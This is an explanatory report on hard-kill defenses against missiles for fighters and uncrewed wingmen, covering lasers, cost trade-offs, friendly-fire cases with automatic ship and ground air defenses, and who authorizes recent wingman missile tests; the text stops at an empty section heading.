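Fighters do shoot down cruise missiles, which is easier than shooting down a missile fired at them. In September 2026, a Ukrainian MiG-29 destroyed a Russian Banderol, a light cruise missile, with an old R-60 short-range missile, according to Militarnyi's *MiG-29 Shoots Down Russian Banderol with an R-60 Missile* (2026). The Banderol was not attacking the fighter, so the pilot could choose when to fire.

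Uncrewed aircraft can also shoot down slow targets. A US MQ-9 Reaper drone shot down aerial targets with small laser-guided rockets in a demonstration reported in Small Wars Journal's *The MQ-9 Gets Cheaper Teeth* (2026). The rockets are intended for use against Iran's Shahed attack drone, which flies at about 50 meters per second, a twentieth of the speed in the example above. The test provides little evidence about whether a wingman could stop an air-to-air missile.

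### Protecting helicopters

Helicopters face an easier version of the problem. A rocket-propelled grenade is unguided and flies at up to about 300 meters per second, but a gunner may fire it from only 150 meters away. It then arrives in about half a second, so any defense has to be automatic.

In 2012, the Israeli company Rafael tested a helicopter system similar to the active protection on armored vehicles, and published images of it intercepting a grenade. In the United States, Orbital ATK tested part of its Helicopter Active Protection System in 2015. The interceptor left its launcher, pitched over and flew to a point representing the position of a grenade, rather than at an actual grenade, according to Army Technology's *Orbital conducts live-fire demonstration of helicopter active protection system*.

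The launcher was a fixed ALE-47, the same dispenser that automatically releases flares on the F/A-18 and the Chinook. An air force could convert part of an accepted soft-kill system to hard-kill by loading a different cartridge, although it would also need better sensors and guidance. The War Zone mentions the related US Navy program only in the past tense, and neither system appears to have become standard equipment.

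### Lasers

Light reaches a missile 10 kilometers away in about 30 millionths of a second, so a laser can be aimed without predicting where the missile will be several seconds later. However, the beam has to stay on one spot long enough to do damage. In a 1973 test, a ground-based laser had to stay on a drone's fuel tank for 1.2 seconds to ignite the fuel vapor, according to the US Air Force's 2003 fact sheet *A Brief History of the Airborne Laser*. A missile flying at 1,000 meters per second covers 1.2 kilometers in that time.

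According to the same fact sheet, the Airborne Laser Laboratory shot down five Sidewinders between 26 May and 1 June 1983. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites them as proof that the laser was useful against missiles. But the Air Force's planners considered the laser too bulky, and too weak at long range, to be a practical weapon, and the aircraft was retired in 1984.

The Self-Protect High-Energy Laser Demonstrator, or SHiELD, was supposed to fit such a laser into a pod on a fighter. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, it would have defended the aircraft against missiles fired from the ground and from other aircraft. Janes reported that on 23 April 2019 a larger, ground-based laser standing in for the pod shot down several air-launched missiles in New Mexico. The test did not include the hardest part, getting the laser onto a fighter.

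In May 2024, the manager of the SHiELD laser program told Military.com that the program had ended and that the Air Force had never installed a laser pod on a fighter. An F-15 did fly in 2019 with an empty shell shaped like an early pod, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Military Laser Weapon Programs Are Facing A Reality Check*. Military.com's article, *Another Dead End for Airborne Lasers* (2024), gives two general obstacles to lasers on tactical aircraft, which are generating enough power on a small airframe and keeping the beam focused in turbulent air.

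Even in still air, the size of the optics limits how tightly the beam can be focused. The smallest spot that a lens or mirror of width w can produce at distance L is roughly 2.4 × λ × L / w across, where λ is the wavelength. For infrared light of one micrometer, optics 10 centimeters wide and a missile 5 kilometers away, the spot is 12 centimeters across, about the width of a Sidewinder's body. Turbulence and vibration spread the energy over a larger area, so the beam has to stay on the missile longer.

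The Air Force is trying again to develop an airborne laser. In mid-2025, Laser Wars' *The Air Force Is Giving Up on Airborne Laser Weapons (For Now)* reported that the service was stopping this work. The newsletter corrected this in December, in *The Air Force Is Taking Another Run at Airborne Laser Weapons*, after finding $48 million for airborne laser components in another part of the budget. The Air Force confirmed that it planned a new airborne laser program for fiscal year 2027 (which began in October 2026). Its request for a beam director, the turret that aims the laser, calls for optics of about 10 centimeters that work at Mach 0.8. General Atomics has also published pictures of its drones with lasers, but a spokesman said they were not for any specific government program, according to Laser Wars' *The US Military Wants Laser-Armed Drones for Domestic Air Defense*.

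### A wingman that defends its leader

A wingman could also fire at a missile that is chasing the crewed fighter. If the wingman is off to one side, the missile flies across its view rather than toward it, so the interceptor has to aim well ahead of the missile.

In *Active Target Defense Differential Game with a Fast Defender*, US Air Force researchers Garcia, Casbeer and Pachter (2015) analyze this case mathematically. They treat it as a two-dimensional game between an attacking missile, its target aircraft and a defending missile fired by the aircraft's wingman. All three move at constant speed and can turn instantly. The aircraft and the defending missile cooperate so that the interception happens as far from the aircraft as possible. The attacking missile steers so that it happens as close to the aircraft as possible, where the explosion might still do some damage.

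The paper covers defending missiles that are faster than the attacker and gives the lowest speed at which the aircraft can escape. Written in terms of distances, the formula is

lowest aircraft speed / attacker speed = (WT − β × AT) / WA

where WT is the distance from wingman to aircraft, AT from attacker to aircraft and WA from wingman to attacker, all at the moment of launch, and β is the defending missile's speed divided by the attacker's. If the result is zero or less, the defending missile can reach the aircraft's position at least as soon as the attacker can, and the aircraft is safe at any speed.

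In one example, an attacking missile flies at 1,000 meters per second, a defending missile at 1,200 and a fighter at 300. The attacker is 8 kilometers from the fighter, and the wingman is 12 kilometers away at a right angle to the line of attack. The formula gives (12 − 1.2 × 8) / 14.4, or about 0.17, so the fighter escapes if it steers correctly and flies at least 0.17 times as fast as the attacker, or 170 meters per second. If the wingman fires two seconds later, when the attacker is 6 kilometers from the fighter, the result rises to 0.36. The fighter would then need to fly at 360 meters per second, which it can't do, so the attacker hits it.

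Real missiles can't turn instantly, and they slow down once their motors burn out, so the exact numbers matter less than how distance and delay combine. *The Complete Differential Game of Active Target Defense* (2020) sets up a fuller version of the game, which can end with the attacker reaching the aircraft or the defender reaching the attacker.

Cooperation requires a lot of data. Garcia and colleagues cite earlier work in which the aircraft and the defending missile did best when they continuously exchanged their positions and steering commands. The wingman also needs the attacker's position. If the fighter and the wingman both detect the attacker, their two bearings give its position, provided that each aircraft has the other's exact position and their clocks are synchronized. For a missile flying at 1,000 meters per second, a position report that is a tenth of a second old is off by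 100 meters unless the computer corrects for the delay. A bearing error of a tenth of a degree adds another 17 meters at 10 kilometers. The defending missile's seeker can make up for such errors only if the attacker is inside its field of view when it starts searching.

The two aircraft also have to confirm that they are tracking the same missile and coordinate which of them will fire. Jamming is less of a problem for them than for a wingman far ahead of its leader, because they can fly close together.

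Militaries have considered having uncrewed wingmen shoot down missiles, but there is no public record of one doing so. In 2018, the US Navy asked industry about interceptors for transports, tankers and possibly uncrewed escorts (Trevithick, 2018, *Navy Eyes ‘Hard-Kill’ Defenses For Transport, Tanker, and Possibly Unmanned Escort Planes*). A more recent Navy film shows drones shooting down missiles with lasers during a strike, but the film is science fiction, as Task & Purpose says.

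### Is a cheap wingman worth an interceptor?

Air forces want wingmen partly because they can accept losing them, so spending heavily to protect them looks like a mistake. Suppose a wingman costs $20 million, and a hard-kill system with sensors, launchers and interceptors adds $2 million. Equipping ten wingmen would then cost as much as buying an eleventh. The system is worth buying only if, for every ten wingmen equipped, it saves more than one that would be lost even with jamming and flares. It also takes up weight and space that could be used for fuel or weapons.

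Once the system is on board, firing it is an easy decision. The Miniature Self-Defense Munition has no public price, but The War Zone compares it with Israel's Iron Dome interceptor, which costs somewhere between $40,000 and $150,000. At the higher price, firing two at a missile costs $300,000, which is worthwhile if it raises a $20 million wingman's chance of survival by more than 1.5 percentage points. The price of the incoming missile hardly matters to that choice, although it does matter in a long war, when one side may run out first. A wingman that carries four interceptors and fires two at each missile has none left for the third.

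A few wingmen may be worth far more than their purchase price. The new AIM-260 air-to-air missile costs about $3.36 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Munitions Gets Big Boost from Reconciliation*, so carrying two adds $6.7 million to a wingman's value. The hard-kill system then needs to save only about one wingman in 13 to pay for itself. If the crewed fighters stay silent and rely on one wingman's radar, losing that wingman could force them to reveal themselves or turn back. An air force could fit the interceptors only to the most valuable wingmen and leave the rest with flares.

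The cost of losing uncrewed aircraft adds up, even when each one is relatively cheap. Small Wars Journal reports that the United States lost an estimated two dozen MQ-9s in the first months of its 2026 war with Iran. At around $30 million each, those losses total more than $700 million. The financial case for interceptors is still strongest when a wingman uses them to protect a tanker or a crewed fighter, because they then save a more expensive aircraft and the people in it.

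## What happened when ships, vehicles and air-defense batteries could fire automatically?

Aircraft have almost no combat record of shooting down missiles fired at them, so the best evidence on automatic hard kill comes from ships, tanks and ground batteries. These have stopped many missiles, but their crews have also shot down an airliner and several friendly aircraft, sometimes with the weapon in automatic mode and sometimes by their own decision.

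### From detection to firing

The simplest of these weapons is the Phalanx gun. One radar searches for approaching objects, and a computer checks whether their speed and course fit an attack. A second radar tracks both the target and the gun's shells so the computer can correct the aim during the burst. In manual mode, the gun fires only on an operator's order. In automatic mode, it fires as soon as a target meets its criteria, without a radio check of an aircraft's identity. *Shielding U.S. Warships*, a 1991 Los Angeles Times explainer, describes the Phalanx as the ship's last defense, with a range of one mile. A missile flying at 300 meters per second covers that mile in a little over five seconds.

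Aegis links a warship's radars, displays and missiles, and has a much longer range. Officers set criteria such as speed, altitude and direction in advance and choose how much the computer may do by itself. Usually a person orders each launch. In the most automatic setting, the ship launches missiles at anything that meets the criteria unless somebody stops it.

Patriot, the US Army's main air-defense battery, classifies objects as aircraft or as various kinds of missile, mostly by how they fly. In semi-automatic mode, an operator decides whether to fire. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air-defense systems, reports that in automatic mode the battery can open fire without further human action once an operator has put it in ready status. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, writes for the think tank CNAS (2017) that Patriot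 was one of the first US weapons able to use lethal force with minimal human oversight.

Trophy, made by the Israeli company Rafael, protects tanks. Flat radars around the turret detect a rocket or missile, and a computer calculates whether it will hit the tank. If so, a launcher turns toward the projectile and fires a burst of metal fragments that destroys it a short distance from the tank. The fragments can endanger nearby soldiers on foot.

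| System | What it does in automatic mode | What people can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Fires at objects whose speed and course fit an attack | An operator can block firing or halt a burst |
| Aegis | Launches at objects that meet the officers' criteria | Officers can change the criteria or block a launch |
| Patriot | Launches at objects classified as missiles | An operator can withhold ready status, or veto a launch within seconds |
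| Trophy | Fires at projectiles on course to hit the tank | The crew can switch it off, but has no time to stop a single shot |

Crews can leave a weapon in automatic mode and still prevent it from firing. When USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its one working Phalanx was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on.

### Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

In May 1987, an Iraqi fighter hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Its Phalanx was on standby and never fired. The US military then revised its rules of engagement for the Gulf, stressing that captains did not have to wait to be shot at.

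On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, but its captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), he made it about seven minutes after the aircraft was first detected. Rogers had known of the aircraft for about four minutes, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats with one of its two main guns jammed.

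The crew made two serious mistakes. An operator announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter after receiving a military identification signal, which may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Later, a sailor reported several times that the airliner was descending toward the ship, although the ship's recordings show that the airliner climbed steadily. The officer who passed this report to Rogers could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but didn't.

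Aegis had measured the altitude correctly, and the inquiry concluded that it performed as designed. Its designers had never intended it to recognize types of aircraft. But parts of the design made the crew's mistakes more likely. The large screens that Rogers relied on could not show altitude in real time. When the operator queried the aircraft's identity, the range setting did not follow the airliner automatically, so the equipment may have kept picking up signals from the airfield. Bode and Watts add that the computer changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing far away.

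General George Crist thought the last false altitude report may have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe doubted that it would have decided the outcome. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had access to the same radar data and did not fire, because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane.

### Two Phalanx accidents

The Phalanx's worst known accident in combat happened on 25 February 1991, a few hours after Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. Flares and chaff confused the missile's guidance, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*. Missouri's four Phalanxes were in automatic mode but did not fire, and the missile was out of range of the one on the frigate USS Jarrett, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's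 Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*.

That afternoon, the crew of another British destroyer saw smoke from a burning oil well and warned of a second missile. Missouri released chaff, which fell between it and Jarrett. Jarrett's Phalanx, in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired. Some of the shells hit Missouri but killed no one.

The gun's automatic system misidentified a cloud of chaff as a missile. The people involved had raised a false alarm and left the gun in automatic mode with a friendly ship beyond the chaff. The interaction between the ships' defenses is the most instructive part, because one ship's soft kill (the chaff) triggered another ship's hard kill (the gun). Releasing chaff and switching the gun to automatic were both reasonable precautions against a missile, but together they put Missouri under fire.

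On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft with a Phalanx during an exercise west of Hawaii. The aircraft was towing the target, and both crew members survived. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported the next day that a Japanese official first suspected a mechanical problem. The investigation later blamed the gunnery officer and the captain, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The officer had reportedly given the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within the gun's range.

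The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, an unofficial record, puts the aircraft's speed at 340 knots and the target 5.5 to 6 kilometers behind it, so the target followed a little over half a minute later. The crew only needed to wait that long, but once they allowed the gun to fire, its radar tracked the aircraft.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defense batteries were used to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The battery queried the aircraft's identity and got no answer. The crew had about a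 minute to decide, and they fired a missile that killed both men aboard the Tornado.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the software classified it as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died. According to the defense analyst Paul Scharre, the battery fired because it was in automatic mode when operators readied the launchers in response to an apparent missile. Between the earlier shootdown and this one, a US F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had locked on, attacked what turned out to be a Patriot battery.

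The machine errors included the misclassification and a friend-or-foe identification system that had already performed poorly in training. In the Tornado case, the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the few that Iraq might have. The operators accepted the classification, but the Army had taught them to trust the software, and their batteries had poor links to other radars that might have revealed the error. The officer who made the decision in the Tornado case was a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh from training. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and their skill at tracking everything else in the air had "atrophied".

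Even accurate software would have produced a high share of wrong engagements, because friendly sorties far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If the software mistook only one friendly sortie in 20,000 for a missile, Patriot would fire on about two friendly aircraft, and two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, would be wrong. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported the same actual rate in a review and called it unacceptable. A far higher rate is acceptable for a flare dispenser, because a wasted flare doesn't kill a pilot.

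### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 approaching the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. This time the captain decided to fire. Both aviators ejected safely. About a minute later, Gettysburg fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

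The ship's equipment had failed in ways that resemble the Patriot cases. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation on repeated faults in the identification system and the data link. The sailors on watch did not know the identification system wasn't working. A helicopter landing on the ship had also forced the crew to reduce radar coverage until shortly before the launches.

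The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasizes human failures: too little joint training, poor cohesion, and too little questioning of mistaken decisions on the cruiser Gettysburg. The ship had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. After somebody radioed "Stop shooting at us", almost five minutes passed without a cease-fire order, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The investigators judged the captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent", and the Navy relieved him of command.

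A human decision works as a safeguard only if the person has information that can expose the machine's mistake. Suppose a computer wrongly labels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a missile. An operator with separate evidence, such as an infrared camera image, might catch nine in ten of these errors, leaving one aircraft in 10,000 misidentified. An operator who has only the computer's label might catch one in ten, leaving nine in 10,000. On Gettysburg, the captain and his crew were relying on the same faulty information.

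### Interceptions that worked

Patriot did its main job well in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success against the nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas it protected, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. However, the Army did not fully explain why Patriot failed to target several other Iraqi missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

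Early claims of success deserve some caution. According to official statistics from the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot destroyed 79 percent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report later put the overall figure below 9 percent. The official figures were higher partly because they counted a success whenever a Patriot exploded close enough to a Scud, whether or not the Scud was destroyed.

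In the Red Sea, the Houthis tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times after October 2023, according to a chart in the Gettysburg investigation. By January 2025, the Navy said, its ships had fired 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 missiles in response, along with 160 shells from their main guns. These figures don't show how many attacks were intercepted, but no Houthi weapon had hit a US warship. On 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a cruise missile about a mile away with its Phalanx, the gun involved in the accidents of the 1990s, according to US officials who spoke to CNN.

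Israel reported stopping 99 percent of the more than 300 drones and missiles that Iran launched in April 2024, though aircraft from several countries shot down many of them. When Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles in June 2025, Israeli officials reported stopping 86 percent. The missiles that got through killed more than two dozen people.

Ukraine's results have varied much more. The Pentagon confirmed in May 2023 that a Ukrainian Patriot had shot down a Kinzhal, one of Russia's fastest missiles. But the Centre for Information Resilience, a London research group using Ukrainian air force data, found that the interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 37 percent in August 2025 to 6 percent in September. Russia had apparently changed how the missiles maneuver near their targets.

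None of these figures separates automatic launches from those a person ordered. They are good evidence that hard kill works from ships and from the ground, but much weaker evidence that it works better when the weapon fires automatically.

Trophy provides the clearest case for automatic fire, since a crew can't respond to a rocket that arrives in half a second. It made its first combat interception on 1 March 2011 near the Gaza border, and Israeli officers credited it with protecting tanks throughout the 2014 Gaza war. But on 7 October 2023, Hamas disabled several Israeli tanks, partly by dropping explosives from small drones. Israel has not published a full count of Trophy's interceptions, misses and false firings, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate or compare it with the danger to nearby soldiers.

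### How much control do operators really have?

Bode and Watts argue that automation has left the operators of air-defense systems with a small but almost impossible job. People who once controlled the weapon now mostly monitor it. They have too little to do during quiet hours and lose concentration, then have too much to do when an attack comes. Several short-range systems can fire about six seconds after detecting a target. In that time, an operator who took no part in the computer's assessment has to work out whether it is wrong.

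Their study links this to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output without checking it, which fits the Patriot cases well. They argue that control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know what is happening around them, and can question the computer's choice. They conclude that militaries have quietly come to accept much less than this, and that doing so weakens efforts to write human control into a treaty.

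The evidence supports part of this argument. Bode and Watts examine disasters in detail, which is a good way to learn how control fails but not how often. They do not compare error rates in automatic and manual modes. The Vincennes crew overlooked correct data from the computer, which is close to the opposite of trusting it too much.

The weapon's mode is uncertain in two of their other cases. A Russian-made Buk missile killed 298 people on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014. Its launcher had apparently been operating without the usual radar and command vehicles. An Iranian Tor battery shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020, killing 176. Bode and Watts think the Tor was probably in manual mode. Its operator had tried to call for authorization but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data.

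Bode and Watts reasonably reply that even in manual mode, the machine determines what operators see and how long they have. They object to blaming "human error" alone, as press reports such as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* did after the Vincennes inquiry. But if the trouble lies in displays, communications and training, improving those could help as much as removing automation.

People also control the weapon before an attack, by choosing the mode, the criteria and the area where it may fire. Bode and Watts consider this less important than control over each engagement, but when a Phalanx has five seconds to act, it may be most of the control anyone can have. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has written that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to stay within meaningful human control. It cited their tight limits, the possibility of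 a human override, and their targeting of munitions rather than people.

Militaries corrected some of the faults in these systems. After the Vincennes shootdown, the secretary of defense promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. A seven-year research project followed, and designers changed the Aegis displays to remove obvious sources of error. Since the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million to fix Aegis deficiencies.

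Other faults lasted for years. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed Patriot's identification problems, even though they had shown up in many exercises. It recommended giving operators more control, which meant changing the software, displays and training. Yet Hawley found that the training became only slightly longer and not very different.

After 2003, the Army required Patriot crews to get specific permission from the Air Force authority controlling the airspace before they could fire. That gave another person, with a wider view of the air traffic, a chance to catch a mistake. But ballistic missiles leave so little time to respond that, in Hawley's judgment, the requirement "took Patriot out of the fight".

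## Who authorizes an uncrewed wingman to fire today?

In the United States and Australia, a human operator authorizes an uncrewed wingman to fire, according to both air forces. Turkey's practice is less clear, because the drone maker Baykar announced its wingman's first air-to-air shot without saying who authorized it. Wingmen from these three countries fired missiles at target drones or simulated aircraft in four tests between November 2025 and November 2026. The wingman was not under attack in any of the tests.

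### Turkey's Kızılelma

The Kızılelma is a jet-powered uncrewed fighter. On 28 November 2025, according to The Aviationist (2025), it fired a Gökdoğan, a Turkish missile comparable to the AMRAAM, at a jet-powered target drone. According to Baykar's *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025), the Kızılelma detected and tracked the target with its own radar, then launched the missile, which hit. The head of the Turkish air force watched from one of the F-16s flying nearby.

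*Not today, but soon*, an article in The Strategist (2026), infers that somebody in one of the F-16s most likely authorized the launch. An operator on the ground is at least as plausible, since Baykar normally flies its drones from ground stations. But the article is surely right that a person gave permission, because hardly anyone would let an untested fighter drone decide when to fire with the head of the air force flying beside it.

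The Strategist reports that Baykar expects its Kızılelma drones eventually to patrol and intercept on their own in designated airspace. It says this may mean zones where anything in the air is an allowable target. If so, people would make their decision beforehand, by drawing the zone and keeping friendly and civilian aircraft out of it, and the drone would choose what to shoot inside it.

The Akıncı, a propeller-driven Baykar drone that is not a wingman, has also shot down an aerial target with a different Turkish weapon, according to a February 2026 company announcement reported by Janes.

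### Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat

The Australian test is the best documented. On 8 December 2025, a Boeing MQ-28 used an AMRAAM missile to destroy a jet-powered target drone over the Woomera range in South Australia. A crewed F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter and an E-7A Wedgetail, an airliner-sized radar aircraft with operators on board, also took part.

According to Boeing (2025), the three aircraft took off from separate places. An operator on the E-7A took "custodianship" of the MQ-28, meaning responsibility for its safety and for overseeing the engagement. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the MQ-28 and supplied the sensor coverage. Once the Super Hornet had identified and tracked the target, all three aircraft shared the targeting data. The MQ-28 moved into position, received authorization from the E-7A and fired.

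The head of the Australian air force, Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, gave a matching account the next day. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025), he said the custodian on the E-7A provided the "command authorities" for the MQ-28 to engage and fire.

In the Pentagon's terms, this engagement looks semi-autonomous, because people selected a specific target before the drone fired. Boeing calls it an autonomous weapon engagement, but the drone was autonomous mainly in how it flew.

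FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input* reports that humans gave four commands. That number is a poor measure of human control over the weapon. The MQ-28 should not have fired if the E-7A operator had withheld the authorization to engage. A pilot could send a drone a hundred steering commands and still have no say over the shot if somebody had approved it before takeoff. According to Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot* (2025), neither Boeing nor the government has published full details of how the operators controlled the drone, so outsiders can't check what it would have done if the operator had not responded.

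Australia plans to put the MQ-28 into service. The day after the test, the government announced A$1.4 billion for the program, part of it for six more aircraft of the current version and one of an improved version. Pat Conroy, the minister for defense industry, wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft. Kadidal's *Ghost Bat works with Wedgetail to destroy airborne target* describes an earlier trial in which one operator on an E-7A took control of two MQ-28s.

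### The American YFQ-44A and YFQ-42A

On 15 July 2026, the US Air Force announced its first missile launch from an uncrewed wingman. Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury fired a live AMRAAM over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target", a simulated aircraft. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target" (*In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*, 2026). It was presumably following the simulated data, since there was no real aircraft for its radar to find.

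According to Anduril, its software took in a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired as instructed. Anduril did not say who or what produced the track, or where the operator was.

The U.S. Air Force stated in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that its wingmen "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon.

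In November 2026, the other American wingman, General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance, fired an AMRAAM at a digital target over the China Lake range in California. D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, explains that the Vengeance can carry its missiles inside, which helps it stay hidden from radar, whereas the Fury carries them under its wings. In earlier flights with inert missiles, the Air Force had checked that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely, according to the release quoted by Rogoway (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*. The July statement about human operators applied to the whole program, so it presumably covered this launch too.

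| Test | Source of the target data | Who authorized the shot | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kızılelma, November 2025 | The drone's own radar | Not in Baykar's announcement | Jet-powered drone, hit |
| MQ-28, December 2025 | Super Hornet | Operator on the E-7A | Jet-powered drone, destroyed |
| YFQ-44A, announced July 2026 | Track fed to the drone's software | Human operator | Simulated aircraft |
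| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | Simulated track | Human operator, under the Air Force's general rule | Simulated aircraft |

Both American designs received approval for production in June 2026. The YFQ-42A had resumed flying only in May, after a crash grounded it for a month. Rogoway reports that the Air Force wants at least 500 of these first wingmen by 2032. Trevithick (2026) reports in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* that the Air Force expects the first to enter service before the end of the decade. Their main mission will be air-to-air combat, so the rule on weapons release will matter from the start.

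### How pilot and software divide the work

A wingman's software works in layers. Flight software keeps the aircraft stable and on course. Above it, mission autonomy software works out how to carry out the pilot's orders.

The US government owns a reference architecture for the mission layer. It sets common standards for how mission software exchanges information with the rest of the aircraft, so that the Air Force can install one company's software on another company's drone. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply the mission software.

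In a test reported in February 2026, an F-22 pilot changed the waypoints of an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone, had it fly combat patrols and ordered simulated engagements (The Aviationist, *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test*, 2026). The F-22 carried the government's reference software. In early October an F-22 pilot similarly gave high-level directives to a YFQ-44A, and the drone's software carried them out (D'Urso, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, 2026). Crewed fighters had flown alongside both American wingmen over the summer without controlling them, so the operator in the July missile test was probably not in a fighter's cockpit.

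Airbus divides the work in a similar way. It says its MindShare software takes over the missing pilot's tasks and coordinates the mission among crewed and uncrewed aircraft when installed on several of them.

Software like this can work out the shot, move the aircraft into position and then wait for a message giving permission before it releases the missile. Neither the Air Force nor Anduril has described the mechanism in this much detail, but if it works roughly this way, the Air Force could let its wingmen fire without permission by changing only software and orders. Crews already make a similar choice when they set the F/A-18's flare dispenser to automatic.

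The Air Force's July release also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the program, as saying the tests showed that wingmen can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This is harder to reconcile with strict human control. On a narrow reading, the pilot picks one enemy aircraft and the drone handles positioning, timing and release. That reading fits Anduril's description of the test, and the Air Force calls the wingmen "semi-autonomous" in the same release.

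But "parameters" could also mean an area, a time window and a type of aircraft. A pilot could authorize the wingman to shoot any enemy fighter in a certain block of sky during the next ten minutes, and the drone would then select the target. The Air Force could still say that a human had decided to release weapons. The two readings differ in who looks at the individual target before the missile is fired, and the press release does not make clear which is meant.

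### European plans

None of these missile tests involved a European wingman. Germany has several candidates. Airbus announced in July 2025 that it would put its own mission software on the American XQ-58A Valkyrie and offer the aircraft to the German Air Force for service by 2029. The Munich company Helsing presented its CA-1 Europa wingman that September and planned a first flight for 2027. Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, has teamed up with Anduril on a European version of the Fury.

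In Britain, BAE Systems unveiled a wingman called Brontanax in July 2026. Flight tests are due in 2027 and service around 2030, according to Aviation Today's *Global Aviation Round-Up from Aircraft Value Intelligence (AVN)*.

France announced in 2024 that a stealthy combat drone would accompany the F5 version of the Rafale from about 2033. Dassault Aviation, which leads the work, described the drone's control as autonomous with a human in the loop. Dassault's chief executive, Eric Trappier, has since stressed "controlled and monitored" AI for both the Rafale F5 and its companions, The Strategist reports. Monitoring is a weaker promise than approval, because a drone that needs approval can't fire until the pilot acts, while a pilot who is only monitoring it might not be able to stop it in time.

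Two larger programs pair a new crewed fighter with drones. France, Germany and Spain planned a shared fighter and drones called remote carriers under the Future Combat Air System, or FCAS. Dassault and Airbus argued publicly throughout 2025 over who should lead work on the fighter. The governments had promised a decision on the next phase but did not make one by the end of the year, which put the shared fighter in serious doubt. The dispute affects the drones less because France and Germany are both pursuing wingmen for fighters they already fly. Britain, Italy and Japan are developing the other fighter under the Global Combat Air Programme, or GCAP. They want it in service in 2035 and expect uncrewed aircraft to fly with it.

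The Strategist predicts that European countries will probably let their wingmen fire only with human permission. The forecast is reasonable given what European officials usually say about autonomous weapons, but no one has yet had to apply it as a rule, and most of these aircraft are years from carrying a missile.

### When the link fails

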